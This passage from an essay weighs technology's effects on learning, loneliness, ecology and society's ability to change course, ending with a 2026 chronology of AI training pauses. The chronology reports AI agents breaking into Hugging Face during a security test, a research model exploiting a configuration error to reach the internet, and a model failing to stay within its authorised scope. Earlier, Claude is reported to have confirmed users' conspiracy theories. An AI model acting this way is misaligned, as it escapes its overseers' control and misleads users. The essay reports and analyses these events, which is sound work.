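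Most of the harm seemed to fall on people who asked the assistant for answers. They scored 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who had it and ignored it scored 89%, compared with 77% for people who had no assistant, although both groups had worked unaided. The people who ignored it were evidently better at fractions already, so the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints is partly due to differences between the people in each group.

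The simplest explanation for both sets of results is that people who let a machine solve the problems get less practice. That would also explain why AI can help when people still solve the problems themselves. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. The ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, and its gains did not differ significantly from those of the tutor group.

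But people may not choose the version that teaches. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they used it mainly to get answers. FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. One researcher quoted there fears that a "cognitive surrender" may also be happening in writing and science. None of these studies followed people for years, and Liu and colleagues say that most earlier evidence that AI causes people to lose skills was correlational or came from small samples. It is still unknown whether daily use would add up to a large loss or people would adjust as they did to calculators.

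### Companions and advisers

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI examined the worry that chatbots will replace human company. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

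People who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This was the most worrying result, but participants decided how long to chat, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the chatting. The conditions that the researchers assigned at random had small and mixed effects. For example, people assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot.

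Across the whole group, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they cannot say whether ChatGPT or the season caused these changes. Participants chatted for only about five minutes a day on average, so the study is weak evidence about people who spend every evening with an AI companion.

A third kind of study looks at what people already do with AI. *Who's in Charge?* examines how an AI might lead users away from the truth or from their own values. In its example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could tell her that the forest is scrubland, when endangered species live there. It could pressure her into thinking that jobs always matter more than trees. Or it could write a public comment for her that doesn't say what she thinks. Losing a skill does not by itself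 count as being led away, because people who use GPS and can no longer steer by the stars can still see what is true and act on what they care about.

For the paper, four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used that company's AI to rate 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

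A percentage this small is sensitive to mistakes by the AI doing the rating. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% is 1,140. If the AI wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be errors. The paper reports that over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. That is reassuring about the ratings in general, but it does not rule out errors at this rate. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

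The individual cases are more persuasive than the numbers. Some users sent partners or relatives messages Claude had written for them, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, some by ending relationships, and most still believed the theories. In a separate sample of conversations that users rated, the risky ones got more approval than average. Approval is a poor guide here, as it was for Huxley's citizens, because a conversation that misleads someone may also persuade them that it went well.

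The share of risky conversations in that second sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The paper does not establish why, but the users who leave ratings may have changed, or people may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters. The paper also does not compare these conversations with what people would have done without Claude. Friends and horoscopes give bad advice about relationships too, but nobody has rated that advice on the scale of the paper's 1.5 million conversations.

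### What welfare can say about human nature

These studies can show whether a particular change helps or harms people by a particular measure. They do this best for small changes, such as using an AI assistant or spending an afternoon in the woods, because researchers can assign some people to the change and not others. Researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up in an industrial or a non-industrial civilisation, so comparisons between whole ways of life have to use societies that also differ in climate, history, religion and health care.

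Evidence about welfare cannot settle a claim about human nature on its own. Suppose researchers followed two groups of children for fifty years and found that those who grew up with AI assistants gave up sooner on hard problems, but were just as healthy, as satisfied and as fond of their friends. Someone who cares only about welfare could consider this unimportant. Someone who thinks that effort is part of a genuinely human life, in Jonas's sense, would see a serious loss. They would agree about every figure in the study, and a longer study with more children would not bring them closer to agreement about whether the difference matters.

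Poor welfare would not settle the question either, because mismatch arises when people's bodies have not changed to suit their environment. A population that had changed enough to enjoy traffic would score better on every test Longman and Shaw could give it.

Evidence can still rule out the claim that people cannot be content in an industrial society, because hundreds of millions say they are. A critic who says that these people have become content with too little needs an argument about what a human life should contain, which satisfaction surveys cannot provide.

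## What technological civilisation is doing to the natural world

Much of what has made people healthier and richer has also taken land, water and fuel from the rest of the living world. Scientists measure the damage in several ways, and the most often quoted figures are easy to misread.

### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed nine planetary boundaries. Each is a limit on how far people can safely alter one of the processes that keep the Earth stable, such as the climate or the water cycle. The reference point is the Holocene, the mild period of about 11,700 years in which people took up farming and built cities. Researchers track each boundary with one or two indicators. One climate indicator is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. The boundary is 350 parts per million, and the concentration is now 426, according to *Årliga hälsoundersökningen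 gjord* (2026) in the Swedish magazine Miljö & Utveckling.

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), which Rockström directs, checks the planetary boundaries every year. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that people have crossed seven of the nine. All seven are getting worse, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, and four are in the high-risk zone. The ozone layer is within its limit, which Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an online companion to the assessment, attributes to the worldwide ban on the chemicals that were destroying it.

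NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* explains that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and possibly irreversible changes. It does not mean immediate catastrophe. Each breach adds one to the count, however far past the limit people have gone. Nater's *Pushing closer to catastrophe* (2025) cites figures from the 2025 assessment that put the extinction rate at more than ten times its boundary and the indicator for ocean acidification, which falls as the sea becomes more acidic, at 2.84 against a limit of 2.86.

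The German broadcaster DW gives the earlier counts as three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. Some of that rise reflects new research, because in 2009 nobody had worked out how to assess synthetic chemicals. According to a caption in *PHC Assets List*, a set of materials from an earlier edition, researchers have still not quantified the zone of increasing risk for these chemicals.

### Extinctions and the weight of wild mammals

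The conservation charity WWF estimates in its *Living Planet Report 2026* that species are going extinct at least 100 times as fast as they did before humans. Scientists usually put that earlier rate at around one extinction per million species a year. At 100 times that rate, 1% of species would disappear each century. Half would be gone in about 7,000 years, which is very fast by geological standards but slow compared with most political problems.

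Recorded losses are smaller. *Circling the drain* counts just under 700 vertebrate species that have died out or been reduced to captive populations in the past 520 years. That is about 1% of known vertebrates, or roughly 19 species per million a year. The true figure must be higher, because many species vanished before anyone described them. DW reports that over 47,000 species, about 28% of those assessed, are at risk of extinction. If half of these died out within a century, the extinction rate among assessed species would be well over ten times the current estimate.

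Most threatened species are not yet extinct, so some researchers estimate the total weight of animals instead of counting species. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their livestock together. According to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon's team is based, wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while people and domesticated mammals have reached 1,100 million. The wild share of the total has therefore dropped from about half to about 5%. Much of this drop comes from the growth in people and domesticated mammals. Even if wild mammals still weighed 200 million tonnes, their share would be only about 15%.

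These estimates are rough. Another group used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, call that method's results unreasonably high. Even adding all 55 million tonnes to the 60 million would leave the wild share below 10%.

The decline of wild mammals began before industry. Our World in Data estimates that their biomass has fallen by about 85% over the past 100,000 years, with land mammals dropping from 120 to 90 million tonnes before farming began. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* describes the prehistoric figures as very uncertain. Still, hunters with spears probably helped to exterminate mammoths and giant sloths, so markets and machines cannot account for all of the loss.

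### What a 73% decline means

The Living Planet Index, which WWF produces with the Zoological Society of London, tracks 35,803 populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. Between 1970 and 2022 these populations declined by 73% on average: 50% of them shrank, 43% grew and 7% were stable. *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (Ritchie, 2026) explains that the average does not mean that 73% of wild animals have gone or that 73% of species are declining.

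The index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the changes together and takes a root. If the geese on a lake increase from 10,000 to 11,000 and the frogs fall from 100 to 5, the geese are at 1.1 times their old number and the frogs at 0.05 times theirs. The square root of 1.1 × 0.05 is about 0.23, an average decline of 77%, although the lake has 905 more animals than before. If four more frogs died, the average decline would be about 90%.

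The real index also gives some populations more weight than others, but it is similarly sensitive to small populations. Using an earlier version of the data, Brian Leung and colleagues found in 2020 that leaving out the 2.4% of populations with the steepest falls turned an average decline of more than half into a slight increase. This suggests that the worst damage is concentrated, though those populations still matter because they are the most likely to disappear. Daily Sabah's *Global wildlife populations decline 73% over 5 decades* (2026) reports average declines of 95% in South America and 85% among freshwater species, compared with 59% in the sea.

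Successive editions do not show a trend either. The figure rose from 69% in 2022 to 73% in 2024, but Ritchie points out that almost none of the change happened in those years. The researchers had changed which populations they included, which shifted the whole line.

### Recoveries, harvests and emissions

Some declines have reversed. Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026) reports that wild tigers increased from about 3,200 in 2010 to 5,700 in 2025, though some of the increase probably reflects better counting. Green turtles moved from "endangered" to "least concern" in 2025, after people in about 80 countries spent decades protecting beaches and changing fishing gear. Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna are no longer overfished.

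Farming is the largest cause of habitat loss, so higher yields could spare a lot of land. Since 1961, farmers have increased the world's cereal harvest about three and a half times on roughly 14% more land. At 1961 yields, today's harvest would need about three times as much land as it now uses. That comparison overstates the land saved, because with lower yields food would have cost more and people would have grown and eaten less. James Stevenson and colleagues allowed for this in 2013 and estimated that the improved crops of the Green Revolution had kept 18 to 27 million hectares out of farming, an area about the size of the United Kingdom. Their estimate is far lower than the simple calculation suggests, though it covers only part of the rise in yields.

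Economies can also grow while their emissions fall. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions roughly halved between 1990 and 2023, while its economy grew by about 80%. Its emissions still fell, though by less, if the goods it imports are counted. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that eleven rich countries had cut their emissions while growing, but that at their current pace a 95% cut would take more than 220 years on average. They could speed up, since solar power is now the cheapest source of new electricity in most countries. Worldwide, emissions from fossil fuels were still rising in 2025.

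AI accounts for a small but growing part of this. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 for all purposes, including AI, or 1.5% of the world's total. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3% of the total. Companies may build faster than the agency assumed, and a large data centre can strain a local grid. But farming uses nearly half of the world's habitable land, so what people eat affects most wild species far more than their use of AI does.

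### Whether ecological damage could bring down civilisation

Damage to nature matters partly because people depend on it. WWF estimates that about half of world GDP, some $58 trillion in 2023, comes from work that depends on nature in some way. A species can die out without putting all of that output at risk. A bakery depends on soil and rain, for example, but it could bake just as much bread if tigers went extinct.

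It is more useful to ask how each kind of damage could end a civilisation, as Kareiva and Carranza (2018) did for the planetary boundaries in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*. Their conclusions differ from PIK's ratings because PIK measures how far people have pushed each process outside its safe range.

| Boundary | PIK's rating in 2026 | Kareiva and Carranza: could it end civilisation? |
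|---|---|---|
| Climate change | High risk | Yes |
| Loss of species and ecosystems | High risk | Unlikely |
| Nitrogen and phosphorus | High risk | Unlikely |
| Synthetic chemicals | High risk | Unlikely |
| Land use | Increasing risk | Unlikely |
| Fresh water | Increasing risk | Yes |
| Ocean acidification | Increasing risk | Yes |
| Aerosols (particles in the air) | Safe globally | Unlikely |
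| Ozone | Safe | Not rated, since it is recovering |

Their most surprising conclusion is that extinctions are "ethical and spiritual losses", but perhaps not an existential risk. They accept that civilisation would end if all species disappeared, and perhaps if 90% did, but nobody is predicting that. Losing half is plausible, but they ask how this would cause a collapse, since the number of species in any one place often stays about the same as newcomers replace those that die out. This is reassuring only if the newcomers fill the same ecological roles. A valley could keep the same number of insect species and still lose the ones that pollinate its orchards.

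Climate, fresh water and acidification worry Kareiva and Carranza more because all three affect food and water, take a long time to show their full effects, and can make one another worse. They also involve feedback. Suppose each degree of warming thaws enough frozen soil to cause another 0.3 of a degree, which thaws more soil, and so on. One degree of warming then becomes 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 degrees. If the feedback is 0.6 instead, the total is 2.5 degrees. A modest error in estimating the feedback therefore produces a large error in predicting the outcome, which helps to explain why Kareiva and Carranza consider scientific ignorance the greatest source of danger.

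That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their confidence about pollution. They expect governments to act in time because the pollutants are well known and the harm appears quickly. According to PIK's latest assessment, some effects of synthetic chemicals may stay unknown until the damage is widespread. If ignorance is the main danger, this boundary deserves more concern than they gave it.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and the same chance for all other environmental damage. He put the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6, most of it from AI and engineered pandemics. He presented these figures as rough judgements. They concern extinction or permanent ruin, whereas Kareiva and Carranza include the collapse of civilisation in a single region, so they can take a threat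 more seriously than Ord without disagreeing with him.

Later assessments differ. In 2024 Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the highest emissions forecasts had become less likely. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that scientists had neglected the worst climate outcomes, which would make any low estimate less reliable. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a forum post, argues that only a greater disaster, such as a war, could destroy 99% of species, and that people would manage the few species they still needed as if on a farm.

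*Underestimating the Challenges of Avoiding a Ghastly Future* is much bleaker, noting that people have halved the mass of the world's vegetation since farming began. But the human population grew from a few million to eight billion over the same period, so this loss by itself did not stop civilisation from growing. Past survival offers limited reassurance where damage takes decades to appear, and a famine could kill tens of millions of people without ending civilisation. Still, the evidence supports fears about climate and water much better than it supports the idea that extinctions alone will bring society down.

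### Whether nature matters for its own sake

Many people who mourn the loss of species believe that nature has intrinsic value, meaning that it is worth something whether or not anyone uses or enjoys it. The philosopher Richard Routley defended this idea in 1973 with a thought experiment about the last man on Earth, who destroys every living thing he can reach, killing the animals painlessly. No human will suffer as a result. If what he does is still wrong, human interests cannot be the only things that matter.

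Perhaps people are only reacting to the man's spite. We can test this by replacing him with an asteroid that hits a forested Earth after the last person has died of old age. Someone who thinks it would be better if the asteroid missed believes the forest has value apart from anybody's character. Many people do think so, but others don't have this intuition, and the story gives them no further reason to change their minds.

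Those who feel no pull often hold that nothing can be good or bad unless it is good or bad *for* someone. A tiger can be hungry or content, but species and rivers have no feelings. Derek Parfit challenged this principle by imagining a society that uses up its resources, so that the quality of life two centuries later is lower than it would have been. The policy also changes who meets whom, so the people alive by then would never have been born without it. If their lives are worth living, it has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the policy is bad, which is a good reason to doubt the principle. But this does not show that rivers have value, because Parfit's example still concerns how well lives go.

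Concern for individual animals can even count against wild places. If a green turtle lays 3,000 eggs in her lifetime and the population is stable, about two of her young survive to breed, and crabs, birds and fish eat many of the rest. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng used this kind of reasoning in 1995 to argue that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. If he was right, the recovery of the green turtle may have added more misery than happiness to the world.

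Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in the original model in 2019 and withdrew the general conclusion. An egg feels nothing, and nobody knows how much a hatchling feels in its last seconds. Destroying wild places also rarely leaves the land empty of animals. Livestock have replaced much of the wildlife, and a caged hen may have a worse life than a wild bird. Although the suffering of wild animals is a serious reason not to idealise nature, it gives little support for welcoming nature's destruction.

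### A rich world without wild places

In a hypothetical year 2500, ten billion people live long, healthy and peaceful lives. Factories make their food, machines clean the air and water, and engineers keep enough spare capacity to run everything for thousands of years. There are gardens and pets, but no forests, reefs or wild animals, and nature has become entirely what Heidegger called stock, meaning a supply kept ready for human use.

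Someone who values nature only because civilisation needs it has no reason to object to this loss, because the civilisation is secure. Someone who thinks nature has value in itself would consider it one of the worst losses in the history of life, and would not think the residents' prosperity makes up for it. If drought and famine had instead destroyed industrial society, leaving a few million farmers while forests spread over the ruined cities, the first person would see a disaster and the second would see partly a recovery. Most people who value forests also value human lives, though, and would not wish for this outcome.

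If people in rich countries long for wild places, their civilisation is failing them even though they have enough to eat. The contentment of people who have never seen a forest and do not miss one is little evidence that it is serving them well. They may be like Elster's fox, which decided that the grapes it could not reach were sour.

The two arguments also lead to different choices today. A government that feared collapse would start with emissions and water supplies, and would have little reason to save a frog that lives in a single valley and has no effect on harvests. A government that valued species for their own sake might make saving that frog one of its highest priorities.

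## Whether societies can still change course

A government that has neglected a frog species can decide to protect it only while some of the frogs are alive. Much the same is true of everything else that critics say technological civilisation is destroying. Misalignment is a harm people can reduce if they are able to correct their errors; otherwise, it may be permanent.

### The case that technology escapes direction

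Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to follow. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined this view and reached a weaker conclusion, that people do choose technologies but each choice commits them to others they never considered. A country that wants electric light also needs power stations, fuel, engineers and laws to protect the supply, and nobody votes on all of these together. The organisations that run such systems then influence the markets and regulators that should control them. People also adjust their aims to suit the means they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, a school that has bought tablets looks for lessons that use them.

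Sociologists have objected that people steer technology more than this suggests. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the example of the bicycle. Young men liked the high-wheeled machines of the 1870s because they were fast and dangerous, while other riders wanted a safer machine. Makers tried many designs before the low "safety" bicycle became standard, and what riders wanted mattered as much as the engineering. But the bicycle was new then, and no city depended on it. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, suggested that society shapes a technology while it is young, and that the technology shapes society once it has grown large.

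In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

Suppose that replacing a harmful technology costs 1 unit in the year people adopt it, that the cost doubles every five years as they build around it, and that replacing it would prevent harm worth 20 units. Replacement costs 16 units after twenty years and 32 after twenty-five, so it stops being worthwhile after nearly 22 years. People can still act if proof of the harm takes ten years, but if it takes thirty, they will sensibly put up with the harm. They could avoid this by finding the evidence sooner or by building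 more slowly. If the cost doubled only every ten years, they would have about 43 years to act.

Collingridge drew a similar lesson and advised people to prefer technologies they could later change or abandon cheaply. The model leaves out the hopeful possibility that inventors will find a cheap substitute and bring the cost of replacement back down.

### The case that open societies repair their mistakes

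Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that political thinkers should stop asking who should rule and instead ask how to limit the damage bad rulers do and how to remove them without bloodshed. He favoured small reforms whose results people could check over grand plans that nobody could test. The physicist David Deutsch extends this argument to knowledge in general in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve, if they find out how, and that the one thing a society must never destroy is its means of correcting errors.

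The two sides draw different lessons from the story of Easter Island. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, repeats Jared Diamond's account, in which the islanders cut down trees faster than they grew back and could no longer build canoes to fish offshore. The lecture concludes that people delay prevention because they must pay for it early and benefit late. Deutsch blames the society for discouraging new ideas, which kept its members from finding another way to live. The story itself may be wrong, since a 2024 study of ancient islanders' genomes found no sign that the population had collapsed before Europeans arrived.

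Popper's method works only if people survive a mistake and agree that it was a mistake. John Gray, in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, doubts that they will agree, because what counts as a problem is a value judgement. A rising divorce rate, for example, could be seen as a symptom of family breakdown or as a sign that women have more power. This difficulty is serious for anyone who expects experts to fix a civilisation, but less so for Popper, since voters can throw out a government without agreeing on why they dislike it. They do still have to dislike it, though, and a population that had come to enjoy living with its losses would have no reason to vote the government out.

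### Three attempts at restraint

| | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Heritable genome editing | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people restrained | Production of CFCs, used in fridges and spray cans, and similar chemicals | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Emissions in some countries, but not in the world as a whole |
| Who did it | Every country, under the 1987 Montreal Protocol | At least 75 countries, and most scientists in the field | Nearly every country promised to, and some did |
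| Cost | About $235 billion by 2060, on a 1997 estimate | Small so far | Over $2 trillion a year in clean energy investment, much of it profitable |
| How long | Since 1989, and still holding | Since the 1990s, with one known offender | A treaty since 1992, with world emissions still rising in 2025 |

Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on a worldwide treaty only after British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. A few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, supported a ban once it expected to sell the substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that American officials expected the benefits to the United States to far exceed the costs even if no other country acted. Richer countries also paid poorer ones to switch. In 2018 scientists found from air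 samples that somebody was emitting a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

The restraint on editing the genomes of human embryos is limited evidence that societies can change course, because few people have wanted the procedure. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found no country that expressly permitted using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. If editing became safe and offered children an advantage, the rules would be seriously tested for the first time. An American start-up, Preventive, raised money in 2025 to research embryo editing.

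People burned fossil fuels, the main source of greenhouse gases, for almost everything, and for decades had no cheap substitute. A country that cut its emissions paid the whole cost and received only a small part of the benefit. Much of the rest would go to future generations, who, as the Australian Treasury's lecture points out, cannot vote or pay anyone to protect them. In 2025 the world emitted about two-thirds more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. Societies have made some progress, however. The United Nations Environment Programme expected about 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100 under the policies of 2025, compared with more than 3 degrees a decade earlier.

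### What seems to have mattered

What each participant lost by stopping seems to have mattered more than how easily others could verify that it had stopped. The climate treaties failed even though governments can estimate one another's emissions fairly well from fuel use. The limits on genome editing have survived so far, although a clinic could hide an edited pregnancy, and hardly anyone gave up anything by not editing embryos. The United States gained from banning CFCs whatever others did. Verification becomes important when participants can gain by cheating, as the factories in China did.

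Having few actors to persuade and a visible harm also helped. Satellite maps showed the ozone hole over Antarctica, but no photograph can show a degree of warming. Three selected cases cannot prove a general rule. Governments can also change some of these conditions. DuPont, for example, stopped looking for CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when they seemed likely. A government that waits for a cheap substitute before it regulates may therefore wait a long time.

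### AI in 2026

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI models, which makes restraint easier. But each has a strong reason to keep going, because its rivals may take the lead if it stops. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, behaved as one would expect of a company in such a multipolar trap when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

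The mood changed in the summer, when employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. That month, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. By mid-August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described the leading companies as "sort of paused", though they had no formal agreement.

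On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eight days later OpenAI had to stop training again, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also shelved the public release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

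The American government was less keen. President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. After training each model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that no security incident prompted the delay. On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In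 2023 its leaders had said it would be difficult to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. OpenAI now said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and it wanted every leading company to make the same commitment.

### How much the pauses prove

These events refute strict determinism, because companies did stop profitable work that they knew how to do. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could stop for long. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of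 two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei expects more from waiting periods, which slow the use of AI to improve AI. He wants a law that would make every leading company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
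| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei, but his general point does not depend on the exact figures. In Collingridge's terms, a delay is useful if people learn enough during it to act before change becomes too expensive, and they would learn very little in a few days.

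Verification is weak too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the documents for its October share sale, and it kept releasing products. The article concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, look for weaknesses in its systems, and later told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards. The groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

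NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as part of a shared yardstick. Perplexity is harder to compare than the CFC levels regulators measure in air samples, because companies calculate it differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist admits, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article.

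A joint slowdown might solve the competitive problem, but companies that agreed to one could be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether they would be. Legislation would settle that question and also bind companies that wanted to continue, which no voluntary pause has had to do. Amodei warned in June that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress. Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. Even if they are right, a rule that outsiders could check might still be a good one.

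Competition with China makes changing course harder. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States is serious. The 2026 pauses cannot settle this disagreement because none lasted long enough for a rival country to take advantage.

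### Slow changes in human life

OpenAI knew in September that something had gone wrong because a model had reached the internet when it should not have, and it knew which training to stop. Suppose instead that pupils slowly lose the habit of working through hard problems, or that workers lose their bargaining power as companies automate one task after another. As in Christiano's story, there may never be a moment when most people agree that something has gone wrong. Pausing training for a fortnight would not address either problem, because people would go on using the models they already had.

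In proposing a limit on superintelligence, OpenAI suggests that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, and that society will have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. People in the industry disagree about this. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei has disputed that report and rejects the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. A technical threshold could enforce a limit on AI's intelligence, but somebody would have to choose that limit first.

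Winner proposed a method, which he called epistemological Luddism, for learning what a technology has done to people. Users would deliberately give up parts of a system for a time and study what happened. Researchers could, for example, pay people to live without phones for a year. Such experiments would be easiest while the older way of doing things is still available. A hospital can try a week without software only if it still has paper records and staff who know how to use them.

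Societies sometimes act on slow changes without waiting for such an experiment. Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. The law resembles the joint exit from TikTok that American students would have paid for. Teenagers can evade age checks, and it will take years to find out whether those who grew up under the law are better off. But Australia can repeal the law if it fails, and Popper recommended this kind of reversible reform.

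## Whether this counts as a catastrophic or existential risk

An existential catastrophe would be irreversible, unlike Australia's limits on children's social media accounts, which could be repealed. Whether civilisational misalignment counts as an existential risk is partly a question of definition, but the answer also affects where money goes. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted $196 million in grants from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, for work on potential risks from AI, although not all of that work concerned existential risk.

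A global catastrophe usually means a huge loss of life, such as the death of a tenth of the world's population. Scholars normally treat existential catastrophes as the worst of these. Civilisational misalignment does not fit this scheme neatly, because it might destroy most of what people value without killing anyone.

### What the definitions include

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It threatens an outcome that "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom divided such outcomes into four kinds:

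- bangs, sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life;
- crunches, in which people survive but can never become posthuman;
- shrieks, in which posthumans arise but realise only a narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable;
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value, or nearly all of them.

Of Bostrom's categories, whimpers look closest to what critics of technological civilisation fear. His main example is the competition among machines that he described at length in 2004. But in his scheme, only a posthuman civilisation can end in a whimper. If ordinary human beings slowly stopped caring about truth or friendship, the scheme would count this as a crunch, but only if it also kept them from becoming posthuman. Bostrom lists Huxley's *Brave New World* as a crunch because its government suppresses progress.

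Bostrom also considers minds that spend some of their resources on hobbies and compete with minds that don't. If property rights held almost perfectly, the hobbyists would keep what they owned while their share of total resources shrank, much as people can grow richer under gradual disempowerment while losing their share of the economy. He thinks whether this counts as a whimper depends on how much potential was lost.

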